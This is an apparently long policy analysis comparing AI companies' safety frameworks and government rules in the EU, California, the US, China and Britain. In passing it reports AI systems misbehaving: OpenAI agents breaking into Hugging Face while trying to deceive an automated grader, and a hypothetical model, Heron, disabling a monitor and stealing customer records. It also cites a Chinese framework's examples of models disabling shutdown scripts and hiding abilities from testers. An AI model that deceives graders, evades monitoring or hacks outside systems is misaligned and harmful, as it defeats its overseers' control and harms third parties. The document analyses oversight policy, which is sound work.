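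In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest risk index among the models had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence and 50% for loss of control. On a benchmark of 31 ways to get around a model's refusals, only 40% of the models scored above 80, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning sign for loss of control, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50.

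These tests can reveal weak safeguards that a company's documents would not mention, and they cover companies that have no published framework. But benchmarks cannot show how well a company protects its weights or whether its leaders would delay a profitable release. They also cannot cover models that the testers cannot use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so an outside monitor could not have tested it.

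### When promises and practice differ

A company's framework can promise more than the company does. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored that promise. In 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a promise of outside testing only where the company thinks a release warrants it, which the critique called weaker but more honest. Someone scoring the texts would have given the new version a lower mark, even if OpenAI's behaviour had stayed the same.

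OpenAI has since gone beyond the weaker promise. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The Preparedness Framework did not require any of this, so a score based on the framework's text would miss it.

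Concordia AI's results also show that a developer's framework may not match how its models behave. xAI's framework names loss of control as one of its two main risks, yet that risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models. In the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, cyber, biological and chemical risks spiked early and then declined, although none of their developers was on METR's list. These trends don't prove that xAI broke its rules or that the Chinese companies had good internal ones, because a risk index can change with a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards.

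Companies may also deliberately promise less than they do, because a written promise limits their later choices and breaking it can now bring legal penalties. Direct inspection is therefore valuable, since investigators with access to a company's records can check what staff did when a rule became inconvenient. But it is the slowest method, and the company decides who gets access.

### Anthropic's nine versions

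Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with a commitment to pause if safety measures fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Clearer rules on which capabilities need stronger protection |
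| 2.2 | May 2025 | A narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, with fewer promises that apply whatever rivals do |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Changes that include new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons |

Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, changed a footnote defining the insiders that the company's security did not have to stop. These had been only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote covered all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. This makes the standard considerably easier to meet, since a skilled employee may be one of the people best placed to steal a model's weights.

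Version 3.0 made a much larger change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place before releasing a model that had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and improve its search for jailbreaks. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all without meeting the standard it recommends.

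Anthropic says it dropped the stricter rule because careless companies would take the lead if only careful ones slowed down, a problem METR foresaw in 2023. It adds that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well happen, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had not happened yet, so it gave up the rule before the rule had forced it to fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The warning makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also suggests that Anthropic could have waited.

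The roadmap replaces some firm commitments with public goals, which Anthropic grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026. The company wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with several months of bug bounties, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. A dated goal with a clear comparison is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But a company can choose goals it expects to reach, and the policy doesn't require it to stop anything if it misses one.

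EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on both the speed of AI research and the release of dangerous models.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023, despite the 2025 revision, and that models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written.

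The rewrite was already late by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. But that version was still in force when OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, in September, and the company had not published the new one by early December.

OpenAI has instead described its new safeguards in a series of announcements. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This is an improvement on the rules in force in July. But these announcements mainly describe current practice, and a framework should also establish what the company will do about its next model.

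The new version will need to allow for OpenAI misjudging a model. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that applies only to models the company already considers dangerous would fail in the same way. OpenAI could avoid this by monitoring every new model from the start of training and relaxing this for a model once it has evidence that the model is weak.

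Another dispute that month concerned the people who would apply the framework. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

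According to both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for separate risks. This could work well, since an expert in biological viruses may know little about hacking, but it could leave nobody examining risks that combine several abilities. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could bypass monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. Having someone with the time and authority to look for such combinations matters more than whether the old team still exists.

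### Learning or moving the goalposts

One reason to see the revisions as learning is that people knew so little in 2023. Companies wrote rules for models that did not yet exist, using tests that nobody had tried. Anthropic presented version 3.0 as the result of more than two years' experience of what worked and what did not. Companies have also learned from one another. OpenAI's separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Meta's framework helped inform OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A company that could never change its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes, and would probably make only very cautious promises to begin with.

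The argument against letting companies revise their frameworks is that a rule has little value if a company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Even well-explained changes can add up, because each version is the starting point for the next, and people may eventually forget how much the first one promised.

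The timing of a change doesn't show which explanation is right. Companies learn most about a threshold when their models are close to it, which is also when they gain most from moving it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to its policy, and in November Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. A company trying to avoid its own rule would be unlikely to announce that it had met the threshold, so this change is poor evidence of bad faith. The insider footnote of 2025 is better evidence for the critics, because it reduced the number of attackers the company had to stop.

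Outsiders need to see such changes to judge them. Anthropic posts every recent version with the changes marked, and OpenAI promises a public log for its Governance Framework. Companies could also state, for each major release, whether their previous policy would have allowed it. The critics would have a strong case if the previous policy would often have blocked releases. But if it would have blocked one for a reason that later proved mistaken, the company would have good evidence that it had learned something.

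GovAI concluded that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it won't keep, but worried that other developers would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable. When a company is honest about making a weaker promise, governments can see how much to expect from voluntary action and decide which abandoned promises to turn into law.

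## How countries' rules and frameworks compare

Governments have turned some of the companies' promises into law, but each has chosen a different set. The European Union and California require developers to write and follow risk management frameworks. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, China combines official guidance with binding rules on content, and Britain tests models that companies choose to share.

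### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Act has extra duties for models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As CSET explains, the makers of these models have four duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model to find systemic risks
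- assess and reduce those risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack, both physically and online.

The Act is vague about how to do any of this, and the Code of Practice describes one way. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. A signatory that ignored the Code would lose the presumption, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act before fining it.

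Under the Code, a company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The framework must describe the company's risk tiers, the protections each tier requires, and when the company expects a model to exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but must do so before it knows the results.

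For each model, the company also writes a report justifying its decision. The public may see little of this. CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code gives companies two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident after they learn that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The European Commission text states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. Companies are also expected to keep the relevant records from the start, because evidence may be gone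 by the time anyone notices an incident.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing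 to answer a request for information.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and the rules for those built into regulated products until August 2028. These rules cover how people use AI in sensitive areas. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

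On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be very important because several of the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed outside the companies for months. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

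It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough staff. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145, including 38 on the AI safety team. If 5 to 15 companies have to follow the safety chapter, as its drafters assumed, that is roughly three to eight safety staff per company. The drafters wanted a safety team of 100. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the AI Office as a whole, subject to the 2027 budget. Political pressure is another obstacle. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law.

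### California and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers fewer companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write and publish a framework. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but fall outside California's law.

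Each developer above the computing threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. The public may therefore see more of a company's framework in California than in Europe, though European regulators have stronger powers to check the information behind it.

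Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in harm
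- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack exposes a gap in this list. It did too little harm to count as any of the first three kinds, so only the fourth could apply. OpenAI might argue that the fourth doesn't apply either, because its agents were trying to deceive an automated grader, not the company. A regulator might reply that the grader was one of the company's controls. A law meant to give early warning should not depend on the outcome of that argument. Europe's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, because it doesn't require an injury.

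The penalties also differ in scale. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a penalty of up to $600 million in Europe for a serious breach, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives the state ways to check it. Lawmakers can then write better rules. This depends on the state receiving the right evidence, and the report recommends strengthening both independent evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents.

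California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Washington's voluntary agreements

No US federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order is aimed at the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published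 it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders could not tell what the tests covered or what result would cause concern.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*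 (2026) notes that the accord remains nonbinding, so missing a deadline would embarrass a company but not lead to a fine.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had several proposals for binding rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three they consider most serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

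| Bill | Who tests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or outside use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers face evaluations but no binding federal safety standards |

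The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, which addresses the weakness that the Hugging Face attack revealed. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models may improve, require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of task that models can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

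Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would be weaker in several respects. It would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, and the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would first have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That is hard before a release, when the evidence is test scores and estimates. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

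State laws have been disputed in other proposals too. A Senate draft from September would have created a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Supporters of a single national rule can argue that it spares companies from following fifty different ones. But Californians would lose existing protections if the national rule were weaker.

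A bipartisan bill introduced in July after the Hugging Face attack would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles, published in October, include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would require independent testing before use and ban the most dangerous systems.

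The most detailed plan for common thresholds is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026. It proposes a hazard scale for AI modelled on the categories the US government uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation.

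Under this plan, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. Each company's framework now defines "critical" differently, and a shared scale would solve that problem. The comparison with germs is imperfect because a model can move up a level when a user gives it a new tool, while a virus in a freezer stays as dangerous as it was.

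### China

China's most comprehensive official statement on AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and it wrote the document under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework gives guidance to developers, service providers and users, and has no penalties of its own. It divides risks into three classes:

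- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as invented facts, poisoned training data and stolen weights.
- Application risks come from how people use it, and include those of AI agents, robots and cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including AI escaping human control.

Loss of control appears in all three classes. Among inherent risks, TC260 describes models that disable a shutdown script, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test and into real systems. Among application risks, it warns of agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times, and its preface warns that AI's ability to improve itself could take the technology beyond what people can predict or manage.

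The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and has an appendix on the grading principles. The same model could therefore count as low-risk in a video game and high-risk in a power station. The EU and California start from the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure but doesn't indicate where people will use the model.

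A second appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. The main text identifies four weak points in agents: identities and permissions that can be hijacked, plans that drift from the user's intention, tools that attackers have tampered with, and corrupted memories. This is practical advice for companies that install agents, whereas Western frameworks concentrate on developers.

TC260's document is different from the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, though the two are easy to confuse. TC260 writes on behalf of the state and covers almost everything that can go wrong with AI, including foreign export controls on chips. The Shanghai framework is unofficial and covers only severe risks, but it has yellow and red lines and test results for named models. TC260's guidance does not specify which score on a hacking test should stop a release.

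China's binding rules for chatbots mostly concern content. Under measures in force since 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". China therefore requires a form of checking before release, but its original purpose was more to control models' output than to find out whether they could attack a power grid.

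### Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and studies how to control them, but it has no power to demand a model or stop a release. The EU Code's drafters pointed out that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", yet still cited it as an example for Brussels. AISI had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks, but wants more experts.

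Companies may cooperate with AISI because its testers are useful to them. A voluntary arrangement can start quickly, but it also lets a company under pressure to release a model give AISI less time or access.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. A G20 agreement would include both the United States and China, which no national law can do. But countries that disagree about enforcement often settle on wording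 that each can interpret as it likes.

### The rules side by side

| Place | Who is covered | Which of the three risks | Who sets the thresholds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Makers of models with systemic risk | All three | Each company, in advance | Orders, market restrictions, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | Cyberattacks without human oversight, and loss of control | Each company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
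| US federal government | Companies that agree to take part | Mainly cyber, in the June order | The government, for its own tests | No legal penalty |
| China, Framework 3.0 | Developers, service providers and users | Cyber and loss of control, with some mention of manipulation | Grading by use, intelligence and scale | None under the guidance, though other laws apply |
| UK | Companies that agree to take part | No legal list | Nobody, in law | No legal penalty |

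A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates these differences. Its American developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, has $10 billion in annual revenue, and wants to offer it as a chatbot and agent in all these places. In tests, Heron finds previously unknown flaws in common software, persuades volunteers to give away money, and once switches off a program monitoring it. The company adds safeguards and releases it. Two months later, a Heron agent assigned to book freight breaks into a shipping firm's computers and copies 50,000 customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $3 million.

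| Place | Before release | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, complete a framework, assess all three risks and justify the release in a report | Probably report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days |
| California | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Report within 15 days only if Heron deceived its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk |
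| US federal government | Offer the model for up to 30 days of assessment, if the company agrees | No AI-specific legal duty, though auditors may ask about it |
| China | Undergo a security assessment and register the algorithm | Follow guidance on monitoring, warning and emergency response, along with general cybersecurity law |
| UK | Give AISI access, if the company agrees | No AI-specific legal duty |

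Only the EU would require the company to do anything about Heron's success at persuading volunteers, and China is the only place likely to delay the release because of Heron's political output. In all five places, the company could lawfully release Heron after judging for itself that the cyber safeguards were good enough, unless a regulator chose to intervene.

### Common ground and differences

Governments agree most about cyberattacks and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is good evidence that experts do too. The report grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, AISI and the EU's AI Office.

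On cyber misuse, the contributors called for harder tests of offensive skill, better tools for defenders, and shared reporting of serious incidents. On loss of control, they wanted ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. TC260's warning about models that hide their abilities concerns the same testing problem. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent.

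The consensus is limited evidence of what governments will do. Its contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the report describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document". Agreeing on research is also easier than agreeing on inspections, because a country gives up little by sharing a better test. Casper and Mindermann argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, but governments have not agreed on such incentives.

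The frameworks differ more on manipulation. The EU makes companies assess it, bans some manipulative uses of AI, and since August has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. One researcher told Soares that such notices do little to reduce AI's power to persuade, and an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggested the same. California leaves manipulation out of its definition of catastrophic risk. TC260 mentions emotional dependence and manipulation in connection with care and companion robots.

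A shared international standard is much more likely for hacking than for persuasion, partly because any rule on manipulation requires someone to distinguish wrongful influence from legitimate speech. American lawmakers have constitutional reasons to avoid giving officials that job. In China, officials already judge what AI systems may say, so a rule against manipulation could easily become another rule about content.

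### Should governments test models themselves?

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers and independent experts would also test the models, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. The paper also proposes graduated limits on AI research that runs without human direction, and "safety brakes" that sit outside high-risk systems and can pause or shut them down.

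Government testers can use information that companies don't have. An intelligence agency may have a secret list of flaws in a country's power stations, or know which methods a hostile state is using, and it can test a model against these without revealing them to the developer. A legal requirement to test models would also apply to every company, so a careful company would no longer lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. Government testers would not have shares in the company whose model they were testing.

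One argument against compulsory testing is that a government with too few experts will either hold up releases for months or approve models it doesn't understand. Delays hurt defenders, who also need new models to find flaws. A hasty approval could be worse than none if customers trusted it or a company used it in court to avoid blame. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's retired hacking exercises did, and a test written into law would be harder to replace.

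Governments could also abuse their power to test and block models. Agencies that test a model's hacking skills learn about flaws that they might prefer to exploit rather than report. A government that can block a model on national security grounds could threaten to do so because it dislikes the model's political answers. The November plan tries to prevent this by barring its examiners from dealing with content or business decisions. Publishing the tests' general standards and letting companies appeal to a court would also help, though an appeal would be worth making only if the court acted quickly.

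Compulsory tests before public release can come too late. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Microsoft's proposed limits on autonomous research address some of the danger inside companies, but its testing requirement also applies before release. The SAFE AI Act's requirement to test before internal use would be more likely to catch such problems in time, provided that "use" included large experiments. Compulsory tests in one country also can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model made in another.

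These objections are stronger against a broad testing regime than a narrow one. Requiring government tests of a handful of frontier models for weapons, hacking and loss of control would need relatively few experts, and would use secret knowledge that only governments have. The case for required tests is much weaker for manipulation, where officials have no such advantage and would have to judge speech. Testing also helps only if a bad result has consequences. The federal government can already ask to examine a model for 30 days, but the company can still release the model afterwards, even if the government finds something alarming.
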